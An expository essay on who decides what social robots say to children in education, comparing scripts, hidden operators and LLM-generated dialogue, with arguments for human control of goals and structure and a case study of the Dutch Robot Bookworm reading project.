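# Who decides what a robot says to a child: human control of AI conversations in education

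## What there is to decide when a robot talks with a child

Social robots are built to interact with people through speech, gesture and facial expression. In education they tell stories, practise vocabulary, discuss books and make music with children, often one at a time or in small groups. Belpaeme and Tanaka, two roboticists, surveyed the field in 2021 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They see the robots' potential mainly in one-to-one tutoring, which schools can rarely afford, and in physical presence, which a program on a screen lacks.

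A robot has a body and a chatbot does not, and *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) excludes chatbots from its review of the field for that reason. The body matters less to the question of who chooses the words, because a humanoid robot, a plush bear and a tablet app can all run the same software and say the same sentence to a child.

### Where the words come from

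The oldest source of a robot's words is a script. Barbie first spoke in 1968, when a pull string set off one of eight short phrases. Adding branches to such a list produces rule-based dialogue, a conversation whose steps people have written in advance. For *Now I have a brain* (2015), James Vlahos watched writers build a very large script of this kind for Hello Barbie, a Mattel doll. The child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The doll sent the recording over wi-fi to the servers of ToyTalk, Mattel's software partner, where a program turned the sound into text and searched it for keywords. If Barbie had asked how the child was, then "good", "fine" or "not bad" led to one reply and "bad" to another. When nothing matched, the doll gave a reply that fits almost anything, such as "Really? No way!" The writers also flagged certain answers, so that weeks later the doll could bring up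 a child's favourite colour or avoid mentioning a grandmother who had died.

The plan was for writers to script all 8,000 of the doll's lines. A person can read that many lines and delete any of them. When an earlier model, the Teen Talk Barbie of 1992, said "Math class is tough", the American Association of University Women protested, and Mattel apologised and deleted the line from the chip. The drawback of a script is that the doll answers a remark nobody foresaw with a stock reply such as "Really? No way!"

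A hidden operator handles surprises better. In the Wizard of Oz method, a person out of sight controls some or all of the robot, while the participant believes it is working by itself. *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) explains that researchers like the method because it lets them try out a system cheaply before the technology for it exists. A teacher can also control a robot openly from a distance, with her face shown on its head. Belpaeme and Tanaka call this a telepresence robot.

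Even when a human operator, or wizard, runs a robot, someone else may have chosen its words. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira, 2026), operators ran a robot head that talked with adults, using either a virtual-reality headset or a screen of buttons. With the headset, the operator spoke freely and the robot relayed the speech. With the buttons, the operator chose each move live, such as asking for an opinion, disagreeing or ending the conversation, and the robot spoke a line from a script that ChatGPT had drafted and the researchers had revised weeks or months before. Operators could also type their own line, but this caused a pause.

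The newest source is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that generates new text in reply to what it is given. An LLM composes each reply piece by piece instead of choosing it from a list. Each piece depends on everything that came before it, including the designer's instructions, the conversation so far and the child's last sentence, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow.

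*ELLA*, a paper on a storytelling robot by Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026), notes that much of the earlier research on robots for children's learning relied on scripts or hidden operators. In 2021, Belpaeme and Tanaka still called unconstrained dialogue "technically impossible". Only five years later, Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of LLM-driven robots.

### Before the conversation or during it

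An LLM can write a robot's lines before a conversation or during it. In offline generation, the LLM writes the lines beforehand, and the robot later speaks them as a script. People can read, change or discard the lines while no child is waiting. In live generation, the LLM writes each reply after the child has spoken, so nobody can check it before the conversation begins.

When a system generates replies live, the only chance to check a reply comes between drafting and delivery. Software can screen the draft then, and so can a person if the conversation is typed and the child is willing to wait. Speech leaves hardly any time for this, because people in everyday conversation answer each other in as little as 200 milliseconds, a figure that Torubarova and colleagues cite. Designers can also test a live system on hundreds of sample remarks before any child uses it. These tests are useful for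 learning how the system tends to reply, but they don't let designers read the exact sentence a particular child will hear.

Many designs mix these methods. A hybrid system combines rule-based dialogue with LLM-generated text, so one conversation may contain lines that a person wrote, lines that a person only read and approved, and lines that no person has seen.

### The decisions inside one conversation

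Whatever the source of the words, someone or something has to settle the following:

- **Educational goal:** what the child should learn or gain from the conversation.
- **Social structure:** the role the robot takes towards the child (tutor, peer, friend) and how it greets, remembers, praises and takes leave.
- **Dialogue structure:** the order and kind of turns, such as greeting, question, follow-up, feedback and ending.
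- **Wording:** the actual sentences.
- **Live reply:** what the robot answers to the thing the child has just said.
- **Checking, stopping and recording:** who reads the lines before or after the child hears them, who can end the talk, and what the system keeps.

Social structure is the least familiar item, but it matters because the robot's role affects what it should say. A robot tutor corrects a child's mistakes, while a robot acting as a peer learner may have to make some itself. Belpaeme and Tanaka describe a robot that researchers presented to children as bad at handwriting so that the children would teach it.

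Wording and live reply are separate decisions. A writer can settle the wording months ahead, but a person or program must still select a line when the child stops speaking. With Hello Barbie, writers settled the wording and a keyword match selected the line. With the button console, the wizard selected it. When an LLM generates live, selection and wording happen in one step, which is a large part of why live generation is hard to supervise.

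### An invented exchange about a storybook

Suppose six-year-old Mina has read a picture book in which a goose finds a key and refuses to give it back. A small robot at her school talks with her about the book. Both the book and the conversation are invented.

The robot opens with "Hello, Mina! Last time you told me you like geese." This is mostly social structure, since someone wanted the robot to greet children by name and mention earlier meetings, as an acquaintance would. A designer probably wrote that into the program, though a teacher could have asked for it. The line also depends on a decision about recording, because the system kept something Mina told it a week ago. Her parents or the school could have refused that. The robot's maker could also have built it without a memory, and a law could have required that.

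The robot then asks, "Why do you think the goose kept the key?" The goal is to get Mina thinking about motives. A teacher who cared more about vocabulary would have wanted a question about the word "refuse". The dialogue structure puts the question straight after the greeting and makes it one that a yes or no won't answer. A person may have written the wording for this book, or an LLM may have written it offline, with or without a teacher reading it afterwards. Neither Mina nor an adult listening could tell which.

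Mina answers, "She was scared they'd shout at her. My dad shouts when I lose things."

Now the robot needs a live reply. A script might catch the keyword "scared" and produce "Poor goose! What would you say to her?", which keeps to the book but ignores the father. A hidden operator would hear the second sentence and could respond to it gently or fetch a teacher. An LLM generating live might say "That sounds hard. What happens when he shouts?" This reply is kind, but it also moves the talk from the book to Mina's home, drops the teacher's goal, and invites a six-year-old to give private information to a system that may store it. Possibly nobody decided on any of that. A free live reply can change the goal and the dialogue structure along with the wording, so a person who has settled the first two on paper may find that the robot didn't follow them.

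Designers can restrict the reply, for example by instructing the LLM to acknowledge a child's remark about home in one sentence, return to the book and alert an adult. If the LLM follows the instruction, a person has decided what kind of reply the child gets, and the LLM determines only the wording.

Suppose there is no such instruction and the robot asks its question about the father. Mina says, "I don't want to tell you." The robot replies, "That's all right. Shall we see what the goose does next?" Mina has decided not to answer, but her decision stands only because a designer, or the LLM's training, made the robot accept her refusal instead of repeating the question.

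The robot ends the conversation with "You're my best friend, Mina. See you on Thursday!" A toy company might like that line, since a child who thinks of a toy as her best friend will come back to it. A teacher might keep the farewell and cut "best friend", but she can do that only if she sees the line before Mina hears it. If the system stores a transcript, she can read it that evening and change what happens on Thursday, but Mina will already have heard the line.

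### Who could decide

The exchange brought in a good many people who were not in the room. The main candidates, with the means that each of them has, are these:

| Possible decider | What this party can settle | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The goal, the occasion, sometimes the rules of the talk | Lesson plan, written instructions, presence in the room |
| Parent | Whether the child takes part; at home also themes and times | Consent, settings, the off button |
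| Researcher or designer | Social structure, dialogue structure, fixed wording | Script, program, instructions to the LLM |
| Robot maker | Voice, appearance, microphone, memory, default role | Product design and updates |
| Model supplier | What the LLM tends to produce or refuse, in every product that runs on it | Training, terms of use, replacing one model with another |
| The state | Which products and which uses of children's data are lawful | Legislation and enforcement |
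| Child | Whether to answer, what to bring up, when to leave | Talking, keeping quiet, walking away |
| The model itself | Whatever the others have left open | Generating the text |

In the last row, saying that the model decides means only that its output determined what the robot said, and that no person chose or approved the line before the child heard it. It does not mean that the model is answerable for the result.

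One person can fill several rows, as when researchers design a robot and run the sessions with it. More often the rows belong to people who never meet. The company that supplies the model doesn't know Mina exists, but the way it trains the model affects what she hears about her father. Her teacher, who knows her well, may be unable to change what the robot says.

### Which human controls what

This is why we can't say which of two systems has more "human control" without naming the human and the decision. Hello Barbie's writers controlled the doll's wording completely. Working from a brief from Mattel, they prepared replies for a child who asked about God, bullying or whether she was pretty. A mother who would have answered the question about God differently had no part in writing the reply. A teacher, by contrast, might write a paragraph of instructions for a chatbot and never see its replies.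 No person has written the words her pupils read, but the goal comes from someone who knows them.

"Human control" can also cover people who want different things. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (Eggers and Sievers, 2026) sets out principles for a music robot in a kindergarten. Educators must be able to understand and control the system's decisions, and children must keep their choices, be free to withdraw, and determine how long the interaction lasts and what form it takes. Both are forms of human control, but they conflict when a four-year-old wants another song and the educator wants the group to put its coats on. Someone has to decide beforehand who can end the interaction when they disagree.

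Control over one of these decisions also doesn't give a person control over the others. A parent who can switch the robot off controls whether the conversation continues, but she has no influence on the sentence that made her want to stop it. Some researchers, including Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction*, want people to keep control of the social and educational structure even where an LLM writes some of the sentences. This position at least specifies which decisions people should make.

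## Why people should set the goals and the structure, and the objections

Malnatsky and colleagues argue that in educational conversations between robots and children, humans "must retain control over both the social and educational structure". Under this approach, which they call "better safe than sorry", education specialists set the objectives and design the structure, and an LLM at most suggests ideas to them. An LLM may also write some of the robot's sentences where writing them by hand would be impractical, as it did for the team's reading robot, but people check those sentences before a child hears them.

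Malnatsky and colleagues give two reasons for this thesis, and both concern things that LLMs do badly. Three more arguments, which they don't spell out, lead to roughly the same place from facts about children and about authority. With their premises written out, the five are:

1. **Reliability.** A planned order of turns serves the educational goal. LLMs often stray from a planned order. So people should fix the order and keep the LLM from changing it.
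2. **Suitability.** A child should hear only things that are true and right for her age. Nothing guarantees that an LLM's sentences are either. So people should check them first.
3. **Legitimacy.** To choose what a child should learn is to choose between values. Only people with a mandate, from her family, her school or the voters, may make that choice for her. An LLM has no mandate. So people who have one should choose the goal.
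4. **Vulnerability.** Children trust robots and grow attached to them. Whoever settles the robot's role can use that trust for the child's good or against it. So people with a duty to the child should settle the role.
5. **Responsibility.** Someone has to answer for what the conversation does to the child. It is unfair to blame people for what they had no power over, and a machine can't take the blame. So the people who will have to answer need power over the goal and the structure.

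### Reliability and suitability

Suppose Mina's teacher has planned three turns of conversation about the goose that kept the key. Mina will say why the goose did it, find something in the pictures that supports her answer, and then say what she would have done. Mina says the goose was scared, and an LLM replies, "Yes! You can tell from the way it hides behind the barn." The reply is friendly and accurate, so an adult listening might not notice that it gave Mina the evidence she was supposed to find herself.

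Leaving the plan is sometimes right, though. Good teachers do it when a child bursts into tears or has a better idea. A robot should therefore be judged on whether it had a good reason to leave the plan, which is harder to measure than whether it left.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If LLMs stray, something should hold them to the plan, but an ordinary program can do that, and the premises don't show that a person must have made the plan. For example, one LLM could draft the three turns, and a rule-based program could hold another LLM to them. The reliability argument doesn't rule this out, even though no person would have chosen the structure.

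The suitability argument does include a person as a checker, but requiring a guarantee is too strict. Nobody can guarantee what a teacher will say either, and people wrote and approved the Barbie that complained about maths class. It would be better to compare how often bad lines occur in scripts and in live replies, and what happens afterwards. A bad line in a script is the same for every child, so one complaint is enough to find it and one deletion removes it. A bad live reply may reach a single child with no adult nearby and never recur in the same words, so the people who run the system may never learn of it.

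The frequency of unsuitable replies still matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a live system produces one unsuitable reply in 10,000, and a thousand children each hear twenty replies a week. About two of those 20,000 weekly replies would be unsuitable. If the next model were ten times better, there would be about one every five weeks. At some point a school could reasonably decide that this risk is smaller than others it already accepts. It would also want to know how bad the unsuitable replies are, since advice to keep a secret from her mother could harm a child far more than a joke she doesn't understand.

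Designers can also make bad replies less common without reading any replies. Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education*, concede that nobody can fully control an LLM-driven robot's behaviour by computational means. They propose controlling what it knows instead: its role and limits, the course material, and the facts about a student that it may use. This makes good replies more likely but doesn't guarantee any particular sentence.

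Both arguments weaken as models improve, which can happen quickly. In 2021, Belpaeme thought free conversation was technically out of reach. Four years later, Janssens and Belpaeme (2025) wrote in *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* that LLMs had enabled social robots to hold open-domain conversations (conversations on any subject) by themselves. Malnatsky and colleagues seem to expect similar progress. They may try limited live adaptation in tightly controlled settings as software for checking replies in real time improves, and they want better automatic checks so that they rely less on human moderators. Their two reasons therefore justify caution for now, but a lasting case for human control would need other reasons as well.

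### Who has the right to choose the goal

People who agree on all the facts about Mina can still disagree about whether her ten minutes with the robot should go to words, to motives, or to the question of whether keeping someone else's key is stealing, because they have different ideas of what a six-year-old needs. An LLM may one day predict better than any teacher which exercise will teach her the most words, but that wouldn't settle how she should spend the time.

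Mina's teacher should set the goal even if, as a defender of autonomous robots could argue, a model trained on enough lesson plans might pick the same one. Correctly guessing her decision doesn't give the model the authority to make it, just as correctly guessing how a parliament will vote doesn't pass a law. This matters in practice when a parent objects, because a model's guess leaves the parent with nobody to argue with. A teacher can give her reasons and change her mind, and if she won't, the parent can go to the head of the school.

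Tasks that look technical can also involve value judgments. *The rise of automated teaching technologies*, an essay on a university blog, discusses software that points teachers to the pupils who most need attention. The essay grants that an overworked teacher might be glad of it, but the arrangement raises the question of whether machines should make such decisions. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether the pupil who "most needs" attention is the one with the lowest marks, the one whose marks are falling fastest, or the one who has stopped talking, and that choice affects which pupil the teacher helps.

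In practice, the teacher often competes for control with a company rather than with the model. Vonschallen and colleagues observe that developers alone often decide what a robot of this kind knows, and that the result may not match what users and specialists want. Developers are human, so their control would satisfy a thesis that called only for *human* control. Under the legitimacy argument, however, they also need a school or a parent to have given them the job. The same applies to researchers, who may know more about reading motivation than anyone at the school, but whose authority to choose a goal for Mina comes from the school and the parents who let them in.

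Of the state, parents and teachers, the state has the widest mandate, because legislatures and ministries set curricula for all children and answer to voters for them. But a curriculum can require six-year-olds to learn to talk about characters' motives without specifying the goose book, and no minister knows that Mina's father shouts. A parent's mandate covers only her own child, but it includes matters that many schools leave alone, such as what to tell the child about God. The state and the parents delegate a teacher's mandate to her. Under the English legal principle of *in loco parentis*, she must look after her pupils as a reasonable parent would.

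By this argument, teachers should choose the daily goals in a classroom, within limits that the state and parents set, and parents should choose the goals at home. A toy company that chooses the goal alone has a mandate only if buying the toy gives it one, and a purchase could hardly do that unless the company said plainly what the toy was for.

The argument doesn't help when two mandates conflict. A teacher may want the robot to ask about Mina's family, because children understand a book better when they connect it with their own lives, but her father may not want a machine to ask about them. Both adults have some authority, and Mina has a claim of her own.

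The argument mostly doesn't apply to the wording. Voters don't approve a teacher's sentences, and a ministry that sets a curriculum leaves the wording to textbook writers. Delegating the wording is ordinary, and it doesn't become illegitimate just because an LLM does the writing. But some wordings imply a position. "Why was the goose so naughty?" assumes that the goose did wrong, while "Why did the goose keep the key?" leaves that open. "You're my best friend" settles the robot's role. So a teacher who delegates the wording needs some way to see what the LLM wrote, at least afterwards, and to change the instructions or take the job back. That is much less control than approving every sentence in advance, which she would need the suitability argument to justify.

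### Trust and blame

Belpaeme and Tanaka describe research in which children told a robot more about bullying at school than they reported on an anonymised form. They count this as a benefit, and it may well be one for a bullied child. They add that the robot can pass selected information to school staff if the child gives permission. But the finding also means that a child may tell a robot things she would otherwise keep to herself, no matter who owns it or what the owner wants to know.

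Amanda Sharkey, a British researcher on the ethics of social robots, described the dangers in a paper covered by EdSurge (2017). A child who believes that a robot cares about her may be sad when it is away or prefer it to classmates who don't do as she tells them. Children grow attached to teddy bears too, but a child has to imagine everything the bear feels. A robot moves and answers, which makes it harder for her to tell whether it returns her affection.

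It is uncertain how common such effects are and how long they last. Sharkey herself says that nobody knows how a relationship with a robot affects a child's later relationships with people, and she cites work showing that children are selective about whom they believe. The research also tends to focus on adults. Atuhurra (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed more than 250 papers from four years of a leading conference in the field and found that most studies recruited people aged eighteen and over.

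The vulnerability argument, unlike the reliability argument, gets stronger as models improve, because a better model makes a more convincing friend. But it is a poor argument for human control as such. Sharkey describes a trial at a Japanese elementary school in which researchers placed a robot in a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds for eight weeks. They programmed it to tell the children that it would share a secret with them if they spent time with it. The secret, such as the name of its favourite baseball team, depended on how long the child had spent with it. People designed this entire scheme, years before LLMs existed. It was fairly harmless in a research project, but a company that earns money from children's attention could use the same script while keeping the social structure entirely under human control.

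The argument supports control by people who have a duty to the child and nothing to gain from her attachment to the robot. That may rule out letting a toy maker decide how the robot handles friendship and farewells, even if the company's own staff write every line.

Like the legitimacy argument, the responsibility argument supports control over goals and structure much better than control over wording. People often answer for things they didn't control in detail. An employer pays for damage that an employee causes at work, and most people find this fair, since she chose the employee, set his tasks and could have dismissed him. By that standard, a teacher who has to explain to Mina's father why the robot asked "What happens when he shouts?" should have been able to choose the robot's task, limit it and stop it, but she need not have approved the question beforehand.

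The argument is also compatible with either way of bringing blame and power together. A school can give the teacher power over the robot, or the law can place the blame on the company that already has the power. The second option would satisfy the premises just as well, even though it would leave the teacher with no control. The argument does rule out a familiar third arrangement, in which a company sets the goal, the role and the limits, while a teacher who can only turn the robot off takes the blame.

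### Roles that should not go to a robot

Sharkey questions an assumption behind all five arguments, that the robot should be talking with the child in the first place. She rejects putting a robot in charge of a class. She would accept, with caution, a robot as a companion or peer, or as a companion that needs the child's help, and she supports telepresence robots where they bring children a teacher they could not otherwise have. She told EdSurge that "any suggestions that you could replace a human teacher with a robot are misguided". In *Robot teachers* (2015), a short commentary, she had gone further, arguing that robots cannot teach in any meaningful sense and that schools should use them only as tools.

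Sharkey objects to putting a robot in charge mainly because she doubts its judgement. A silent pupil may be working or sulking, and a noisy one may be contributing to the discussion or disrupting it, so a teacher has to understand what pupils intend in order to praise or reprimand them fairly. Sharkey doubts that rules written in advance could replace that understanding, because the programmer would have to foresee too many situations. She also draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's argument that a moral sense grows out of the biology of attachment, which robots lack.

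Sharkey was writing before LLMs, and she says that her conclusions rest on what robots could do then and in the near future. Her point about foresight is a stronger objection to a script than to an LLM, which can at least respond to a remark nobody expected. The biological argument is also open to doubt, since a machine might apply fair rules without having a moral sense of its own, just as a thermostat regulates heat without feeling cold. Her claim that children need adults who care about them and whom they can take as models is much less likely to become outdated, because better judgement would not make a robot a person who cares about Mina.

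The thesis of Malnatsky and colleagues leaves this out. A teacher could set the goal, plan every turn and write every sentence, then work elsewhere while the robot takes the class alone. People would have complete control of the conversation, but Sharkey would still object. She cites a 2012 survey of more than 27,000 Europeans in which 34% wanted to ban robots from education, and 60% from the care of children, the elderly and disabled people. People might answer differently now that they have chatbots on their phones.

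Sharkey reviews the usual reasons for putting robots in classrooms and finds only one convincing, that a robot can sometimes offer children something they wouldn't otherwise get. She thinks saving money on teachers is a bad reason. But the case for more autonomous robots starts from the same reason she accepts.

### The case for a robot that adapts by itself

Eva Verhelst, Ruben Janssens and Tony Belpaeme state their aim in the title of their chapter, "Enabling Autonomous and Adaptive Social Robots in Education", in Lampropoulos's *Social Robots in Education* (2025). An autonomous robot runs the conversation without an operator, and an adaptive one changes what it says to suit the learner.

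Verhelst et al. describe a prototype of such a robot for language learning. The learner and the robot make up a story together. Speech recognition turns the learner's words into text, an LLM continues the story using vocabulary the learner should pick up, and an image generator supplies pictures to help with the meaning. The robot doesn't explicitly correct the learner's mistakes. The design follows theories that people acquire a language by using it with someone rather than by studying its rules first.

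A script can't do this, because if a child decides that the dragon in the story sells ice cream, no writer will have prepared the next line. For a goal like this, fixing the sequence in advance would defeat the purpose, because the child learns from her own contributions. Belpaeme and Tanaka point out that children learn their first language by talking with parents and other children, but at school they often learn a second one from word lists and grammar rules, largely because a teacher has no time to converse with each of them.

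Defenders of scripts admit part of this. Malnatsky and colleagues write that rule-based conversations often feel mechanical and fail to adapt to a child's interests or needs, which is why they turned to LLMs. Vonschallen and colleagues say that scripted robots were hard to use in education because students' needs differ so much. A writer prepares a script with some child in mind. The more a real child differs from that one, the worse the script will fit, and the children it fits worst may be the ones who need help most.

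Konijn, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Social Robots for (Second) Language Learning in (Migrant) Primary School Children*, give staff shortages in primary education as a reason to look for new technology. They compared a robot with a tablet in storytelling exercises for 63 children aged four to six. Belpaeme and Tanaka cite research in which human tutoring had an average effect of d = 0.79 compared with whole-class teaching, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored pupil does better than nearly four in five of the pupils taught only in class. A robot could give extra help to a child who has fallen behind without interrupting the lesson. It doesn't lose patience, and some learners are less anxious about speaking a foreign language to it because they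 don't feel judged.

One objection to human control is that a "better safe than sorry" approach overlooks the harm of leaving children without help. A bad reply leads to a complaint, but nobody reports it when a child gets no individual help all year. Human checking also uses up the time that the robot was supposed to save.

### What remains in dispute

The word "autonomous" makes the disagreement look wider than it is. In the story-building prototype, people decided that the learner should acquire vocabulary, that the robot should act as a tutor and build a story with her, and that it should avoid explicit correction. They based these decisions on theories of language learning that a teacher could read and reject. They left the wording and much of the sequence to the LLM. Verhelst and her colleagues can therefore accept the legitimacy argument without giving up anything that makes their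 robot work, provided that a school can choose such a robot knowing what it is for.

The effect sizes don't show that live generation teaches better than scripts, either. The figure of 0.79 is for human tutors. Belpaeme and Tanaka also report 0.76 for computer tutors that guide a pupil through a problem step by step, and 0.70 for early robots, but these come from reviews of 2011 and 2018, before robots could converse freely. If those figures are right, systems with restricted conversations were already getting most of the benefit of human tutoring. But they may not apply everywhere. In one study that Belpaeme and Tanaka describe, five-year-old Dutch children had seven twenty-minute English sessions with a robot, and their scores on a comprehension test rose from 3.47 to 7.69 out of 34. Children who used a tablet application learned about as much. So a school that chooses the cautious design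 gives up a benefit of unknown size.

A live reply can also adapt only to what the robot takes in. Verhelst et al. list the limits of speech recognition and the limited adaptability of LLMs among the barriers to their system. If the software mistakes "my dad shouts" for "my dad's shirt", the robot may ask Mina what colour it is. Janssens and Belpaeme add that robots still make little use of what people convey without words, so a robot may carry on cheerfully while Mina stares at the floor. They propose vision-language models, which process images together with text, as the remedy. This could well work, but a camera would have to be pointed at the child throughout the conversation, and somebody with a mandate would have to agree to that.

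People who have thought about these robots tend to want them in a supporting role. Vonschallen and colleagues interviewed six students and six lecturers about a robot for studying at home, and sorted some of the answers under "advise – not decide" and "support – not replace". One student said he should always be able to tell the robot he was done for the day. The interviewees were adults at universities, and a six-year-old is less able to insist on stopping, so we can learn little directly about children from the interviews. Tisza, Markopoulos and colleagues consulted sixteen experts in two rounds for *Generative AI-powered social robots in education*. The experts saw promise in robots that support teachers and disadvantaged learners, but judged the most important opportunities to be the least feasible. This suggests that the children who most need a robot's help will wait longest to get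 it.

If a child would get no help otherwise, it seems right to accept a somewhat higher risk of a clumsy reply. Her need is a reason to offer the robot, and perhaps to let it improvise, but it doesn't give the company that makes the robot the right to choose what she learns or a reason to present the robot as her best friend. Schools also have to be honest about whether she would really go without help. If a school brings in a robot because it stopped looking for a teaching assistant, it has created the shortage that the robot relieves, which is the cost-cutting that Sharkey warns about.

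The objection about time is harder to answer. If an adult has to approve every reply live, twenty children talking with twenty robots will need many adults. Setting a goal and planning the order of the turns take far less time, because a teacher can do both once for the whole class. Checking sentences in advance falls somewhere in between. A person can read them in an afternoon, and children reading the same book can use the same lines about it. The work grows when every child reads a different book, because the lines can't be reused and the person checking them won't have read most of the books.

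## Robot Bookworm, a script with machine-written lines checked in advance

The Dutch project Robot Bookworm used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which the researchers called Leo. It talked about books with 100 primary school children aged nine to eleven, once a week for four weeks. Each child was reading a different book. An LLM wrote the lines about the books offline, and people could change or reject them. Malnatsky and colleagues present the project as a working example of the human control they argue for.

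### A hundred children and a hundred books

The project began out of concern that Dutch pupils were reading less and less, a trend described in VU Amsterdam's *Fighting the reading crisis with a reading robot* (2023). In October 2023, VU researchers Mike Ligthart (social AI), Lisa van der Sander (education) and Nina Sangers (language and communication) launched a pilot at a school in Bergen. They planned to ask pupils, teachers and library staff what they wanted from a reading robot, and then to hold the weekly talks in spring 2024. They aimed to make children want to read, which they expected would eventually improve reading comprehension.

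Earlier reading robots used far fewer books. In Sweden, Jessen, Arvola and colleagues designed and tested robot book talks in a class of 19 pupils aged ten and eleven (*Reading with Robots*). The teachers chose four books, two thick ones for keen readers and two easy ones, and the researchers wrote the script themselves (Linköping University, 2024). At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, researchers programmed a robot called Minnie with hundreds of comments on 25 books. Children read aloud to Minnie, and every few pages it made one of these comments.

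Several children could use each of those scripts, but in Robot Bookworm someone would have had to read a hundred books and write lines about each one for just one child. Malnatsky and colleagues say the robot needed over 1,000 personalised lines, a little over ten for each child, or two or three for each conversation. The team also had only limited metadata about each book, so they could not be expected to know its plot in detail.

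### The kind of talk the script imitates

The script follows the principles of dialogic learning, in which children learn through purposeful conversation instead of lectures. The approach has roots in Socratic questioning, and its modern form draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. In this view, children come to understand something by putting their own views into words and comparing them with other people's. The adult asks open-ended questions, such as "What would you do differently?", and also offers opinions so that the child isn't simply being quizzed. The adult also connects the material to the child's life and helps when an idea is too hard.

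Dialogic reading applies this to books. One of its routines is called PEER, for prompt, evaluate, expand and repeat. Suppose an adult asks why Peter Pan doesn't want to grow up, and the child says, "Because of school." The adult evaluates the answer, expands it ("Yes, he'd have to go to school and then to an office"), and has the child repeat the fuller version. The adult can prepare the prompt in advance, but can evaluate and expand the answer only after hearing it.

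### From the goal to the finished line

After the specialists settled the goal and the structure, the designers wrote a rule-based script for the talks. Some blocks contain no LLM text. In these, Leo greets the child, chats a little and finds out what she likes. There are also blocks with reading tips, in which Leo and the child read together briefly or the child makes a bookmark with a reading plan on it.

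Other blocks have gaps that the LLM fills before the talk. For instance, the designers decided that Leo would ask a question about the book, give an opinion and then ask a follow-up question, but they left the wording open. The LLM's prompt combines what the team knows about the book with the child's profile and the educational aim. For a child who likes adventure and is reading *Peter Pan*, the result might be "If you could fly like Peter Pan, where would you go first?"

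A second prompt then has an LLM score each line on six criteria: appropriateness, understandability, accuracy, relevance, engagement potential and reflectiveness. The first prompt contained the same criteria, so this step in effect checks whether the lines follow the first prompt's instructions. Finally, human moderators see the lines with their scores and can accept a line, edit it, or have the LLM write a new one.

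Malnatsky and colleagues illustrate this with a joke. A child's profile lists pirates as a favourite motif, and the LLM writes: "Why don't pirates ever use grammar checkers? Because they're always speaking 'Arrrr-chaic English!'" To get the joke, a ten-year-old has to know the word "archaic" and roughly what a grammar checker does. The validator flags it as too complex for the age group and gives it a low score. A moderator sees the score and orders a replacement, and the LLM writes a better one. In a sample conversation about the same book, Leo asks what you call a pirate who likes to skip school, and the answer is "Captain Hooky". Both jokes depend on English puns, so Dutch pupils probably heard different ones. *Fitting Humor* (Malnatsky and Ligthart, 2025) is about matching a robot's humour to children's ages.

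Telling the LLM how old the child is and trusting it to write accordingly would be less work. *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation* (Rudenko, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this approach with a chatbot meant for a kindergarten robot. The chatbot was instructed to give short answers in language that six-year-olds can understand. A researcher then typed in 51 questions of the kind children ask about robots, such as "Can you walk?"

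The chatbot did well on vocabulary, as 89.4% of its words were ones children typically know before they turn six. But its sentences were often too long. Over a third had ten or more words, while six-year-olds usually speak in sentences of seven to nine. An average reply contained 5.5 pieces of information, about twice what a preschooler can hold in mind, and 72.5% of the replies didn't directly answer the question. Rudenko and colleagues conclude that "prompting alone is insufficient". They used two small models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Leo's children were also several years older. Still, the test shows that an LLM can follow one part of an instruction but not another, which is a good reason to check its lines after it writes them.

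Rudenko and colleagues mostly used ordinary language-processing software for their measurements, which counts the words and clauses in a sentence and looks up the age at which children usually learn each word. The Bookworm team could run every line through the same software. It could not judge the content about pirates, but it would flag a twenty-word sentence even if the LLM validator had given it full marks.

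### The lines that score well

Malnatsky and colleagues write that the moderators concentrated on low-scoring lines and "only glanced through" high-scoring ones to save time. The team had over 2,000 lines to validate, and a moderator would have had to get to know 100 books and 100 children to judge each line properly. The researchers call their method labour-intensive even with this shortcut.

Because of the shortcut, a bad line with a good score has a fair chance of reaching a child. Malnatsky and colleagues don't report how many lines the validator flagged, how many the moderators changed, or how many bad ones got through. To illustrate with assumed figures, suppose that 2% of 2,000 lines, or 40, are unsuitable. If the validator flags 80% of these and the moderators fix every flagged line, 8 remain among the high scorers. If the moderators catch half of those at a glance, 4 reach children.

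The real number could be lower, because the talks needed over 1,000 lines and the team had over 2,000 to validate. Malnatsky and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the LLM may have written several candidates for the same gap. If only half of the accepted lines were used, about two of the four bad ones would have ended up in the talks. Each line was meant for one child, so two or four children out of a hundred would have heard something unsuitable over a month. Most schools could accept that if the line was a baffling joke, but far fewer could if it was a cruel remark about a child's weight.

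This calculation depends on the 80% and the half, and both are likely to vary with the kind of mistake. Anyone can see from the line alone that a pun on "archaic" is hard for children. But suppose the LLM writes, "Why do you think Wendy decided to stay in Neverland for ever?" Wendy goes home at the end of the book, but the question is clear, open and suitable for a ten-year-old. The validator can catch the mistake only if the metadata mentions the ending or the model was trained on the story, which is likely with *Peter Pan* and much less likely with a recent Dutch children's book. A moderator who hasn't read the book will also miss the mistake.

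For mistakes of this kind, we might assume that the validator flags 30% and a glance catches one in ten of the rest. Out of 40 bad lines, 28 would then get past the validator and about 25 would get past both checks. The child may well be the first person who knows the book to read the line. She could correct Leo, and a good teacher would be delighted, but Leo's next line is already written and would not take her correction into account.

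To give the LLM more information, Malnatsky and colleagues propose a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and passes it to the LLM before it writes. They also want to add fact-checking software to the validator. These changes should reduce mistakes about books, if someone can supply the facts about each one.

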